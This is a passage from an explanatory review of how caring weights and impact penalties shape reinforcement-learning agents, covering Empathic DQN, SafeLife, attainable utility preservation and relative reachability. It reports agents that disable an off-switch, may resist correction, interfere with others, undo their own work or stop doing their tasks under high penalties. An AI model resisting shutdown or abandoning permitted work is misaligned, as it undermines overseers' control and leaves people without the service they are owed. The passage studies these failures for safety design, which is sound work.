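The fence also leaves the group worse off. It saves the gardener 20 points, but the robot loses 50 and the passer-by (agent 3) loses d. The gardener does better as the robot's weight on the gardener rises, but the passer-by, on whom the robot's weight stays at 1, does worse.

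This depends on how many people pass. If five people came along after the robot instead of one, the fence would save the gardener 100 points, and the robot would build it once its weight reached 0.5 + d/20. With a four-step detour, that threshold is 0.7, so a robot that cared about everybody equally would build the fence, and the group would be better off.

### The mail room

In another experiment, Alamdari and colleagues replaced the others' expected return with their ability to do a task at all. The agent fetches a key, collects a package from a locked mail room, and leaves the key in one of three places. One of five other agents, all equally likely, will want a package next, but some of them can't enter every room. W is the probability that the next agent can reach the key.

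| α₂ (with α₁ = 1) | Where the agent leaves the key | Others who can reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Room 1, the nearest | 40% |
| 5 | Room 2 | 80% |
| 25 | The common area, the furthest | 100% |

The agent loses 1 point for each step, so if it chose the best policy, its choices limit how far apart the places can be. Moving the key from Room 1 to Room 2 raises the probability by 0.4, which is worth 2 points at a weight of 5, so Room 2 was at most two steps further away. Moving it to the common area adds another 0.2, which is worth 5 points at a weight of 25, so the common area was at most five steps beyond Room 2.

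An agent needs a high weight to achieve the last 20 per cent. Each extra step to Room 2 raises the required weight by 2.5, and each extra step to the common area raises it by 5, because the same walk gives access to half as many people. An agent that starts with the easiest ways of helping will usually need a higher weight for each further improvement.

The weight of 25 in the mail room isn't comparable to the weight of 10 at which the agent built the fence. In the mail room, W is a probability, so a weight of 25 means that the agent will walk up to 25 extra steps to make somebody's task possible. If that person would lose 100 points by failing, roughly what the second agent loses in Craft World, an agent maximising the total would be willing to walk more than 25 extra steps.

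### Swapping places with a cat

Alamdari and colleagues give their agent the others' value functions. Bussmann and colleagues had earlier tried a design that doesn't need them, because it assumes that what is bad for the agent is probably bad for others too. They called it Empathic DQN, after the deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the return an agent can expect after each possible action.

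The agent trains one such network, Q, on its own reward. To find out how another party is doing, it constructs an imaginary state in which the two have changed places, and looks up the value of that state in Q. A second network, which the agent uses to choose its actions, learns the weighted combination

β × (r + γ × best Q after the action) + (1 − β) × γ × best Q after the action, with places swapped

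where r is the agent's immediate reward and β is its selfishness share, so a β of 0.25 is a caring weight of 3.

This only approximates the objective R + w × W, because both Q terms come from the network that estimates only the agent's own reward. The agent therefore values each action as if it would go back to being selfish on the next step. It accounts for help that an action gives others immediately, but not for help that would come only after a series of actions.

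In the first of two gridworlds, a robot shares a room with a cat that wanders at random. The robot earns 1 point for each step it survives, up to 500. If they collide, whichever was above or to the right harms the other. A harmed robot is out of action, and a harmed cat leaves the room. The robot's own reward gives it a reason to harm the cat, because the cat is the only danger in the room.

The less selfish robots harmed the cat less often than the more selfish ones, but they learned more slowly and survived for fewer steps. They eventually learned to stay out of the cat's way. An ordinary agent with a penalty of 100 points for harming the cat also learned to avoid it, but its designers had to think of the cat in advance.

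The second gridworld contains nine batteries, a robot and a human who moves at random. Each party's first battery is worth 1 point, its second 0.9, its third 0.8 and so on. Bussmann and colleagues measured equality as twice the smaller party's reward divided by the total, which gives 1 for an even split. The robot took fewer batteries as its selfishness, β, fell. Equality was highest at a β of 0.5, where the robot weights its own reward and the human's equally. At a β of 1 the robot hoarded batteries, and at 0.25 it ended up with fewer than the human.

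The switching rule explains why equal weights gave the most equal result. Suppose that the human eventually collects every battery the robot leaves. The ninth battery is worth 0.2 to a robot that already has eight, but 1 to a human who has none, so the robot should leave it at any weight above 0.2. The eighth is worth 0.3 to the robot and 0.9 to the human, a ratio of a third. Continuing in this way gives nine transition points:

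| Caring weight above | 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 1 | 1.4 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batteries the robot takes | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

At a weight of 1, the robot is indifferent between taking four of the nine batteries and taking five, the two most even splits possible. At a weight of 3 it should take one or two, and above 5 it should take none, which amounts to abandoning its task. The split at a weight of 1 is even because each extra battery is worth less than the one before. If every battery were worth the same to both parties, a robot with a weight of 1 would be indifferent to who got them.

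The robot probably overestimated how well the human would use the batteries it left, because it imagined itself in the human's place. It would have gone straight for the nearest battery, but the real human wandered about and may have missed some. The method also fails when the two want different things. Bussmann and colleagues point out that a robot may get a reward for plugging itself into a wall, which a cat would not.

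### Did later researchers vary the weight?

Designers of most considerate agents from 2024 to 2026 set the caring weight once or used a few values. Alamdari and colleagues revisited their design in 2024 and suggested, among other things, giving higher caring coefficients to groups with lower expected returns, but ran no new experiments. Mohamed and colleagues tuned a separate weight for each game and group size and reported results for the best settings.

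While tuning their agents, Mohamed and colleagues found a case where the agents were too averse to being ahead. In Clean Up, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, and cleaning earns no reward. An agent that has just eaten an apple looks better off than one that is cleaning, even though apples will soon grow for the cleaner as well. When agents had access to each other's true rewards and a strong penalty for being ahead, they stopped eating apples altogether. This penalty isn't a weight on others' welfare, since it applies to differences between agents' rewards, but it still led to a form of inaction.

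*RACE-SM*, a simulated car that joins a motorway from a slip road, comes closer to a sweep. Poots (2024), in *RACE-SM*, trained it at three social value orientation angles. The car's own reward depends on its speed and on not having to brake behind the car in front. The others' welfare depends on the size of the gap it merges into, how near it is to the middle of that gap, and whether it slows down the car behind. Poots tested each version on 100 merges:

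| Out of 100 merges | 0° (w = 0) | 45° (w = 1) | 90° (w infinite) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hard braking by at least one driver | 9 | 2 | 7 |
| Under 10 seconds from a collision with the car in front | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| Under 10 seconds from a collision with the car behind | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Far from the middle of the gap | 19 | 6 | 36 |

The selfish car cut in front of faster traffic. The purely altruistic car no longer disrupted the car behind, but it often approached the car in front too fast and had to brake hard. It sacrificed its own comfort but kept merging, because Poots defined the others' welfare as a measure of how well the car merges. If the definition had also rewarded staying out of the way, the car might have waited on the slip road.

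The altruistic car's position in the gap was the worst of the three, even though that position counts towards the others' welfare. This doesn't necessarily contradict the rule that others never lose as the weight rises, because the car may have chosen larger gaps or better speeds in exchange. The separate measures don't show whether the others' total welfare went up. They also cover only three angles, which is too few to show where the car's behaviour changed.

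Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025) tried a range of weights in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*. They based their gridworld on a Chinese story in which a boy, Sima Guang, smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. The agent earns 1 point for reaching a goal and loses 0.01 per step. It can smash vats, some of which have a person trapped inside. If it climbs into a vat, it gets stuck too, so it learns from experience that being in a vat is bad. It uses that experience to estimate how much each action would improve the trapped person's position.

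In a layout where the trapped person was well off the agent's route, an agent without the caring term rescued nobody, while an agent with it succeeded in 99.8 per cent of episodes. But when Tong and colleagues varied the term's weight from 1 to 20, the agent's behaviour hardly changed, which they take as a sign that the method is robust.

A more likely explanation is that the whole range of weights lies above the transition point. The agent loses only 0.1 points for ten extra steps, so even a small weight should be enough to justify a rescue. The only visible change was that, at a weight of 1, the agent sometimes smashed a vat to take a short cut. This happened only in layouts with nobody trapped, and it happened because Tong and colleagues had lowered a separate penalty for damage along with the caring weight. A sweep starting at 0.001 would give much more information about when the agent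 begins to care enough to help.

Tong and colleagues also ran Empathic DQN in the same gridworld. It rescued people close to its shortest route to the goal but did poorly when a rescue required a detour. They conclude that its capacity for empathy isn't strong enough, but the way it learns suggests a more specific cause. Empathic DQN values each step as if the agent would be selfish from then on. The agent therefore has a reason to smash a vat next to it, which helps the trapped person at once, but not to walk towards a distant vat, which helps nobody until it gets there. Raising its caring weight would probably not help. Tong and colleagues' own agent receives its caring term as an ordinary reward, so it can plan a route towards that reward.

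Some designs have no weight to vary. In *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), a "mother" teaches the agent during its upbringing which actions are caring enough to be allowed, and the agent then picks the permitted action that is best for itself. The paper also proves that an agent that learns only from its own return behaves exactly the same in two worlds that differ only in what counts as harm to somebody else, which is a formal version of indifference at w = 0.

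The most complete tests across a range of caring weights since Craft World come from games in which every agent has such a weight. Wei and colleagues trained pairs of agents in a version of Clean Up and lowered the selfish share of each agent's objective from 0.9 to 0.1. When both agents have earned the same, this corresponds to raising the caring weight from about 0.11 to 9. The agents cleaned more as the weight rose, and at first they also shared the cleaning more evenly. At the highest weights, the agents' shares of both the work and the rewards became very unequal.

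*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) starts with fully trained selfish agents and makes them share a growing portion of their rewards. As self-interest fell, total welfare rose up to a point in the game Clean Up but declined slightly in another, Externality Mushrooms. Under the study's definition, a game is a social dilemma only if caring about others improves the collective outcome, so Externality Mushrooms isn't one.

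*Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (Albarracin, Pae and colleagues, 2026) uses a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where the switching rule is easiest to check. In each round, two agents simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. An agent weights its partner's payoff by λ and its own by 1 − λ, so its caring weight is λ/(1 − λ).

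If the partner cooperates, an agent gives up 2 points by cooperating and the partner gains 3, a ratio of about 0.67. If the partner defects, the agent loses 1 point by cooperating and the partner gains 4, a ratio of 0.25. As weights, these ratios correspond to a λ of 0.4 and 0.2, the same limits that Albarracin and colleagues derive from their own equations. When they raised λ for both agents together, mutual cooperation passed 50 per cent of rounds near 0.4 and 80 per cent by 0.5. It rose steeply but did not jump, because their agents choose with some deliberate randomness.

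## Why does a rising impact penalty end in inaction?

A designer who can't tell what others want can use an impact penalty instead of a weight on others' welfare. If the penalty per unit of change is high enough, the agent does nothing, because nearly every task changes something and inaction usually doesn't.

### The penalised reward

Under an impact penalty, the agent's reward at each step becomes

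r − λ × d

where r is its ordinary reward, d is the amount of change and λ is the charge per unit. Alamdari and colleagues describe this form in their account of earlier work by Krakovna and colleagues, who tried several ways of calculating d. All of them need a baseline, a state of the world to compare the present one with. It can be the state at the start, the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted, or the state that would follow if the agent did nothing on the current step only.

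Suppose that a task earns the agent G more than idling does, and that doing it causes a total change of D, which the agent can't avoid. If idling causes no measured change, working is better than idling by

G − λ × D

which is negative once λ exceeds G/D. Beyond that point the agent does nothing. When there are several ways to do the task, each has its own G and D, and the agent keeps working until λ passes the highest of the ratios.

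An impact penalty is mathematically the same as a caring weight of λ, with −D (the negative of the measured change) in place of others' welfare, so the results for caring weights also apply. As λ rises, the agent's behaviour changes in jumps. If the agent always finds its best policy, neither the measured change it causes nor its own reward ever increases.

The delivery robot from the earlier example now has a fifth plan, staying at home, which earns nothing and changes nothing. Any delivery makes 2 units of change (a parcel moves and a gate opens). Crossing the garden adds 20 more because it flattens 20 flowers, and each weed the robot pulls up adds 1. As before, the numbers are invented.

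| Plan | Own return | Change | Score under the penalty | Best when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 10 | 22 | 10 − 22λ | λ is below 0.1 |
| Detour | 8 | 2 | 8 − 2λ | λ is between 0.1 and 4 |
| Partial help | 3 | 7 | 3 − 7λ | never |
| Abandon the task to help | −2 | 12 | −2 − 12λ | never |
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 | 0 | λ is above 4 |

The detour has the highest G/D, 8/2, so the robot stops delivering when λ passes 4. It never gardens, because pulling up a weed adds to the penalty just as flattening a flower does. With a weight on others' welfare instead of an impact penalty, the robot would never stay at home, because the detour scores 8 at every weight.

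The designer of this robot can aim for any λ between 0.1 and 4, but that range depends on what d includes. If d also counted tyre marks on the road, say 78 units of them on either route, the ratio for the detour would fall to 8/80 and the ratio for crossing the garden to 10/100. Both equal 0.1, so the robot would stop delivering at the same λ where it used to start taking the detour. With more tyre marks than that, it would trample the flowers at every λ low enough for it to deliver at all. The designer would then need a better measure of change, because tuning λ more finely wouldn't help.

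### Service, inaction or neither

At a very high weight, the agent picks whichever plan scores best on the weighted term, and its own return only breaks ties. Its behaviour at the high end of the range therefore depends on how that term ranks the plans.

| The agent's weighted term | What does best on it | Where the delivery robot ends up |
|---|---|---|
| Others' welfare | The most helpful plan available | In the garden, above w = 2 |
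| A charge for change | Doing nothing | At home, above λ = 4 |
| Losses to others only | Any plan that leaves nobody worse off | Still delivering by the detour, above w = 0.1 |

Helping more always raises a welfare term, until the agent runs out of ways to help. The agent may help even when the weight is modest. In Alamdari and colleagues' simulated kitchen, an agent with both coefficients set to 1 left the next cook better off.

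If the penalty counts only losses, the robot keeps delivering no matter how high the weight is, because the detour leaves nobody worse off. But if every way of doing the task hurts somebody, a high enough weight will still stop the agent.

The choice of baseline can also bring back self-sacrifice. Alamdari and colleagues' losses-only version compares others' prospects with their prospects at the start. If the neighbour's roof began to leak while the robot was out, the neighbour would fall below the starting level, and mending the roof would raise the robot's score. At a high enough weight, the robot would give up its deliveries to mend the roof, even though it hadn't caused the leak. If the baseline were instead how the world would be if the robot had never acted, it would include the leak, and the robot would carry on with its deliveries.

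### SafeLife

In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) tested a range of penalties in a video game built on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that survive, die or come to life depending on how many living neighbours they have. An agent walks around the grid adding and removing living cells. In creation tasks it earns 3 points for each living cell it adds to a marked goal area, and in removal tasks 1 point for each red cell it removes. Once it has done half of the task, it can leave through an exit for another point.

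The levels also contain green patterns, which don't affect the agent's ordinary reward. They are fragile and often next to or tangled up with the goals, so a careless agent destroys them.

During training, the agent lost λ points for every cell, except goal cells, that changed from its starting state, and regained them if it restored the cell. Wainwright and Eckersley deliberately penalized changes to all these cells equally, because an agent with a special penalty for changing green cells would have learned only to pass their test. They scored damage separately, by comparing the final green patterns with those that would have existed if the agent had done nothing.

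The table gives the share of the task that agents completed, followed by the damage to green patterns, both as percentages of the maximum. Each pair is an average over 100 levels, each played ten times.

| Task | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 1.5 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creation, static level | 48 / 35 | 48 / 33 | 42 / 21 | 26 / 13 | 27 / 13 |
| Removal, static level | 76 / 27 | 70 / 21 | 70 / 19 | 49 / 12 | 53 / 10 |
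| Creation, with spawners | 48 / 27 | 39 / 22 | 29 / 23 | 3 / 7 | – |
| Removal, with spawners | 76 / 28 | 70 / 23 | 29 / 10 | 1 / 1 | – |

In the static levels, Wainwright and Eckersley considered a λ of about 1 a good compromise, though agents still did considerable damage. They report that agents tended towards inaction at higher values. The shift was gradual, probably because a level contains many small jobs, each with its own G/D, and an agent would drop those with the lowest G/D first. At λ = 1.5, for example, filling a goal cell for 3 points is worthwhile only if it leaves fewer than two other cells changed.

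Agents that completed less than half of the task couldn't leave the level. On static creation levels, the average episode grew from 499 steps with no penalty to 980 at λ = 1.5, close to the limit of 1,000. Wainwright and Eckersley note that an agent that reaches the limit may have been either too cautious or too inept to finish, so a full-length episode doesn't prove that the agent chose to do nothing.

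A clumsy agent also stops acting at a lower λ than a careful one, because its penalty depends on D, the change it will actually cause. Goal cells were exempt, so a skilful agent could have done much of the work with little penalty, but these agents often disrupted the board by mistake. The small rise in completed removal tasks between λ = 1.5 and 2 is probably noise from training.

In the other levels, the collapse came from spawners, which are cells that keep producing new life at random. Because the penalty was measured against the starting state, the agent was penalised for that new life even if it stood still. In training, leaving one level took the agent straight to the next, where the penalties soon began again. Wainwright and Eckersley explain that this discouraged agents from starting new episodes, and that the randomness of the penalties obscured the reward for the task. At λ = 0.5,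 the removal agent still did 70 per cent of its task, but its average stay in a level rose from 131 steps to 988, some of which it spent destroying the yellow patterns that spawners produce.

In a separate navigation task, the agent only had to reach the exit. It succeeded in 64 per cent of attempts without a penalty, 6.7 per cent at λ = 0.1 and 3.4 per cent at λ = 0.2. Reaching the exit earned 1 point, so at λ = 0.1 the penalty for ten changed cells cancelled that reward, and these levels were full of cells that changed by themselves.

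The penalty didn't protect the green patterns there either. Average damage was 62 per cent without a penalty, 65 per cent at λ = 0.1 and 75 per cent at 0.2. The results varied so much between attempts that the increase may be due to chance. But the penalty could plausibly have made things worse, because agents that failed to leave spent about twice as long among patterns they could disturb just by standing next to them.

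### Attainable utility preservation

Counting changed cells doesn't distinguish pushing a crate aside from wedging it permanently in a corner. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed a measure that does, called attainable utility preservation (AUP). It penalizes the agent for changing how well it could achieve other goals. Once the crate is wedged, the agent can't achieve any goal that involves moving it, but almost every goal is still achievable if the crate is in the middle of the room.

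The designer gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions, which stand for these other goals and may be entirely random. For each one, the agent learns Qᵢ, the return it could get if it took a certain action now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. Its reward for action a in state s is

r − λ × (sum of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|) / (sum of Qᵢ(s, nothing))

The fraction is the total change in what the agent could achieve, compared with doing nothing on this step, divided by the total it could achieve after doing nothing.

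Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small gridworlds, with 30 random auxiliary rewards and a standard λ of 0.67. In four of them, the agent earned 1 point for reaching a goal cell. At the standard setting, the agent reached the goal without pushing a crate irreversibly into a corner or bumping into a person pacing up and down. At low values of λ, it pushed the crate into the corner. At any value above 1, it never reached the goal.

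The upper limit is an exact case of the G/D rule. Reaching the goal ends the episode, so the agent can't earn any more auxiliary reward. The change is therefore 100 per cent of the auxiliary reward it could have earned, and finishing yields a net reward of 1 − λ. With G = 1 and D = 1, the threshold is 1, and any penalties along the way can only lower it. Above the threshold, the agent would not finish even in an empty room with nothing to damage.

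Doing nothing is sometimes right, as in a gridworld where somebody is about to switch the agent off and it can prevent this by disabling the off-switch within two steps. The basic AUP agent left the switch alone only when λ was above 1, and at those values it was no use for anything else. The fault lay in how it measured impact. It compared one action with one step of idling, so it counted only the one extra step that disabling the switch would keep it running, a penalty of 1 before scaling. If it had compared disabling the switch with being off, the penalty would have been 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at the discount factor of 0.996 that Turner and colleagues used. A version that looked nine steps ahead left the switch alone at λ = 0.67 and also passed the other four tests.

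With AUP's baseline, doing nothing is never penalised. If the baseline is the starting state instead, doing nothing may be penalised, so the penalty can lead the agent to interfere rather than stay inactive. In another of the gridworlds, a pallet is on its way to a person. An AUP agent with the starting-state baseline blocked the pallet, while agents with either of the inaction baselines let it pass. But never penalising inaction is also dangerous. Wainwright and Eckersley imagine a self-driving car that selects letting go of the wheel as its least disruptive option.

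AUP also penalises the agent for becoming more capable, even though a gain in ability harms nobody by itself. Turner and colleagues penalise gains again because of the off-switch. Staying on increases what an agent can achieve, so an agent penalised only for losses could disable the switch without penalty, and the losses-only agents in their tests did so.

Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, derives what happens when an agent is rewarded for ability instead. Suppose that the agent will learn its true goal later, with a probability p at each step. Its best policy until then maximises a reward of

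(1 − p) × (expected reward now) + p × (average return it could get from here under each possible goal)

The second part, like a welfare term, rises with the right kind of activity. At a high p, the agent puts itself in a position to achieve as many goals as possible rather than becoming idle. Turner warns that such an agent may stop people from correcting it.

### AUP in SafeLife

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) applied AUP to SafeLife in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, using a single auxiliary reward from a neural network trained to compress the agent's view into one number. On an easy version of the static creation task, they raised λ gradually during training to a final value of 0.1, 0.5, 1 or 5.

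With λ at 0.1, the agent earned 98 per cent as much as an agent with no penalty and caused just over half the side effects. At 0.5 it was more cautious, and as λ rose further it stopped moving. These values of λ aren't comparable with those from the small gridworlds, because this version of the penalty isn't divided by everything the agent could achieve.

The benefits at 0.1 also varied by task. In a separate comparison on the same easy task, the penalised agent caused 28 per cent of the side effects that the unpenalised agent did. The figure was about three quarters on a removal task and 63 per cent on a harder creation task, where the return was lower. In levels with spawners, AUP agents caused 39 per cent of the side effects that agents with no penalty did, and earned 11 per cent more.

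A penalty could never increase the return of agents that always found their best policy, so the unpenalised agents must not have found theirs. Turner and colleagues suspect that the penalty happened to guide the agents' learning. They also trained an agent with a penalty for every changed cell, much as Wainwright and Eckersley did. In levels with spawners, this agent wandered erratically and usually earned nothing.

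They raised λ gradually because an agent that faces too high a penalty early in training has no time to adapt its behaviour, and avoids the penalty by doing nothing. The delivery robot would have the same problem if it hadn't yet discovered the detour. It would compare crossing the garden with staying at home, and give up at λ = 10/22, or about 0.45. If it knew about the detour, it would keep working until λ reached 4. Once it stays at home all day, it's unlikely to discover the detour. So when an agent does nothing under a high penalty, there may be a good plan available that it never learned.

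Another approach is to adjust λ while the agent is in use. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends AUP this way, using a statistical method that guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. An agent that did nothing could stay within that limit unless idleness counted as undesirable, so a designer would still have to check that the agent does its work.

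### Agents that never finish

The AUP agents with a λ above 1 were free to move around, but they avoided finishing because the largest penalty came at that point. A caring weight can create the same incentive if the agent receives its whole caring term at the end, as in Alamdari and colleagues' main design.

Suppose an agent loses 1 point per step and could finish on its next step. Somebody else will then start a task that takes 50 steps and lose 1 point on each, so the others' expected return is −50. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a caring weight of w, finishing is worth −1 − 49.5w to the agent. Carrying on forever is worth −1/(1 − 0.99), or −100. The agent will therefore never finish if w is above 2.

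The G/D rule applies again, because finishing earns the agent 99 points more than idling but adds a penalty of 49.5 for each unit of weight. Finishing doesn't harm the other person, who would lose those 50 points anyway. Idling only keeps the loss from being counted. If the designer subtracted the others' expected return at the start from the caring term, an agent that left them no worse off would incur no penalty for finishing, and would finish at once.

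Alamdari and colleagues prove that the agent will finish if there is no discounting, every step brings a loss, and some policy is certain to finish from any state.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a best policy has some chance of running forever from some state. On an endless run, the agent loses something at every step. There are finitely many states and actions, so these losses can't shrink towards zero, and they add up without limit. The policy's expected return from that state is therefore minus infinity. A policy that is certain to finish has a finite expected loss, followed by a single finite caring term, so it is better, and the first policy can't have been the best.

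The conditions don't include the caring weight, so the result holds even for an extremely caring agent, provided that it gives its own reward some weight. If that weight, α₁, were zero, steps would no longer reduce the agent's total and the proof would fail. The result can also fail if the agent can wait somewhere without losing reward, because it will do so as soon as its weighted penalty for finishing exceeds the reward for finishing. Alamdari and colleagues' experiments met the conditions, so their agents had no reason to put off finishing, whatever their caring weight.

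A designer who needs discounting could give the agent part of the caring term at every step. Alamdari and colleagues describe such a reward, which Krakovna and colleagues used in 2020 to preserve an agent's own ability to do future tasks. On each step before the end, the agent receives 1 − γ times the term for its current state, and when it finishes it receives the full term. An agent that stands still forever then receives a discounted total of (1 − γ) × (1 + γ + γ² + …) times the term. That product equals 1, so waiting no longer avoids the penalty.

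## When does caring more make things worse for others?

Raising the caring weight never leaves others worse off if the agent finds its best policy and W measures what others actually receive. Designers seldom know W that well, and when they get it wrong or leave somebody out, a higher weight can do more harm than a lower one.

### Mistaken estimates

Suppose a plan would lower an agent's own welfare by c, and the agent expects it to raise others' welfare by b̂. The agent follows the plan once its weight on others' welfare, w, passes c/b̂, even if the plan actually harms them. In that case the agent does harm only because it cares, since at w = 0 it would have no reason to give up c. If its choices are partly random, every increase in w makes the harm more likely.

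Suppose the neighbour's weeds in the delivery robot example are wildflowers the neighbour sowed. A day's gardening then leaves the neighbour 5 units worse off instead of 5 better off, but the robot doesn't know this. Between weights of 0.1 and 2, it takes the detour and harms nobody. Above 2, it abandons its deliveries and pulls up the flowers. A designer who responded to the damage by raising the weight would only give the robot a stronger reason to continue.

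The robot would do better if it knew it might be wrong. If it assigns a probability q to the weeds being wildflowers, the expected benefit of gardening is 5 − 10q. At q = 0.25 the robot starts gardening at a weight of 4 instead of 2, and at q = 0.5 or more it never starts. This works only if q is about right. Alamdari and colleagues warn that if their agent's probabilities for what others value are inaccurate, its behaviour may be "actually harmful".

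The kitchen experiments compare an agent that knows what the next cook can do with one that assumes the next cook is like itself. Both have caring coefficients of 1, and a cook loses 1 point for each action. The table lists the first cook's extra steps, then the next cook's.

| Scenario | No caring term | Assumes the next cook is like itself | Knows the next cook's abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | 0 / task fails | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
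| Peanut | 0 / task fails | 1 / task fails | 2 / 0 |
| Salt | 0 / task fails | 1 / 1 | 1 / 0 |
| Cookies | 0 / 0 | 1 / −2 | 1 / −2 |

In Salad, the first cook has to close the fridge or the remaining food spoils. In Cookies, the first cook turns on an oven it doesn't need, which saves the next cook two steps. The two caring agents do equally well in both scenarios because the differences between the cooks don't matter.

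In Peanut, the next cook has an allergy. Wiping the kitchen down takes one step and disinfecting it takes two. The agent that assumes others are like itself only wipes it down, so it uses a step and the next cook still can't cook. A higher weight wouldn't help, because the agent expects no benefit from disinfecting, so c/b̂ is infinite. In Salt, the first cook is tall and may put the salt on the top shelf, where the shorter cook needs an extra step to get it.

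Neither mistake left the next cook worse off than an agent with no caring term would have. But suppose the top shelf were one step out of the tall cook's way and would save another tall cook two steps. At any weight above one half, the agent would take the extra step to put the salt there, where the shorter cook has more trouble reaching it.

### Interference

An impact penalty uses a measure of change in place of others' welfare, and other people intend some of those changes. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) describes a gridworld in which a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal cell, and it can take the dish off the belt on the way without using extra steps.

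With no penalty, the agent usually left the dish alone. When it was penalised for changes from the starting state, it took the dish away to stop somebody from eating the sushi, which would have been an irreversible change. Krakovna and colleagues call this behaviour interference. If stopping somebody lowers the agent's reward by c and prevents D units of measured change, the agent does so once the penalty weight λ exceeds c/D. Here c was zero, so any positive weight was enough.

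One of the penalties that led to interference was relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues had designed to solve a different problem. An earlier measure charged the agent for making the baseline state hard to get back to. That charge reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so an agent that has broken one vase can break a hundred more without further penalty. Relative reachability instead considers every possible state s and asks how much harder the agent has made it to reach:

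d = average over all states s of max(R(baseline, s) − R(now, s), 0)

R(x, s) is γⁿ, where n is the number of steps from x to s, or zero if s can't be reached from x. In a gridworld where the agent had to push a box aside, this measure led it to push the box to a side where it could still be moved, while the earlier measure let it push the box into a corner. But the earlier measure didn't cause interference with the sushi, because the starting state was unreachable whatever the agent did, so taking the dish couldn't reduce the penalty.

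In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), the group, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, rewarded the agent for keeping future tasks possible. They calculated the reward as if a second task, reaching a randomly chosen state, would follow the current one. A future task that takes n steps is worth γⁿ. Tasks involving the dish become impossible once the customer has eaten the sushi, so this agent took the dish in every episode, although it now had to walk further to do so.

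The remedy was to add an imaginary second agent that does nothing during the current task and then starts on the future one. If the real agent would need n steps to finish the future task and the imaginary agent n′, the real agent receives the smaller of γⁿ and γⁿ′. The most it can get for any future task is therefore γⁿ′, which it also gets by doing nothing. If the reward for the current task is removed, no policy does better than inaction, and this is how Krakovna and colleagues formally define having no incentive to interfere. Their proof covers environments without chance events.

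With this change, the agent never took the dish. A version that estimated future rewards with a small neural network interfered 0.05 times per episode, compared with 0.64 without the change. In both versions, the experimenters set the weight on future tasks as high as they could while the agent still completed its current task. Without the imaginary second agent, a weight that high gives the agent the strongest reason to interfere.

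SafeLife shows the same problem on a larger scale. Its penalty for departing from the starting state gave agents points back when they cleared the yellow patterns that spawners produce. In removal tasks with spawners, damage to yellow patterns rose from 9 per cent with no penalty to 91 per cent at λ = 0.5 and 87 per cent at λ = 1. An agent that never touched the yellow patterns would score roughly 9 per cent, because they change at random. Damage to green patterns fell over the same range, so a designer who checked only those would have thought the penalty was working.

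At λ = 1.5, yellow damage fell to 11 per cent, but the agent was doing almost nothing. This inactivity was probably a failure of training, because a higher penalty makes each removed cell worth more to the agent. In creation tasks, yellow damage stayed near 10 per cent up to λ = 1 and rose to 27 per cent at λ = 1.5. Wainwright and Eckersley add that an agent in an otherwise empty region would rather destroy the spawners than let them produce anything.

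A caring agent can interfere too if its W counts only what others can still gain. A customer who is about to eat has more to gain than one who has just eaten, so the agent would score better by keeping the dish off the belt until it had finished its own task. This couldn't happen in Alamdari and colleagues' main experiments, where others act only after the agent has finished. In a shared environment, a designer can avoid it by also counting the rewards others receive while the agent is working.

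### Offsetting

To prevent interference, a designer can measure change against the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing since the start. In that world, the customer eats the sushi, so the agent has no reason to stop them. But the agent may have a reason to undo its own work.

In another gridworld from 2018, a vase is on a belt and will break when it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for taking it off. Some penalties measure change against what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. The vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a change for the rest of the episode. With most of these penalties, the agent took the vase off, collected its 50 points, and put the vase back on the belt to break.

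Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting. The agent lost no reward by putting the vase back, so any positive λ was enough to cause offsetting, as long as the agent was penalised for having moved the vase. Penalties that counted only irreversible losses avoided the problem, because they didn't penalise the agent for moving a vase it could always put back.

Another solution is to compare the world with how it would be if the agent had done nothing on just its latest step. The agent is then penalised once for each change, at the time it makes it, and is not rewarded for undoing it. With this stepwise baseline, the agent left the vase off the belt under every penalty that Krakovna and colleagues tested.

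But an agent should sometimes undo what it has done. In the 2020 paper, an agent has to open the front door to go to the shop, and unless it closes the door, the wind will knock over a vase inside. A stepwise penalty that looks ahead counts the broken vase against the agent when it opens the door. After that, the broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent has no reason to close the door.

*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020) gives a more dangerous example. A car accelerates along a straight road towards a red light, where a pedestrian is crossing. If the car does nothing further, it will run the light and hit the pedestrian. The car was penalised for that outcome when it accelerated, and stopping doesn't cancel the penalty. If every departure from the default is also penalised, braking brings a second penalty. Raising λ then strengthens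 the case against stopping, unless λ is so high that the car never sets off.

| Baseline | Does the agent stop what others are doing? | Does it undo its own task? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| The starting state | Often | No | Charges the agent for changes it didn't cause |
| Doing nothing since the start | No | Often | The designer has to prevent unwanted offsetting in another way |
| Doing nothing on the latest step | No | No | The agent has no reason to undo harmful delayed effects |

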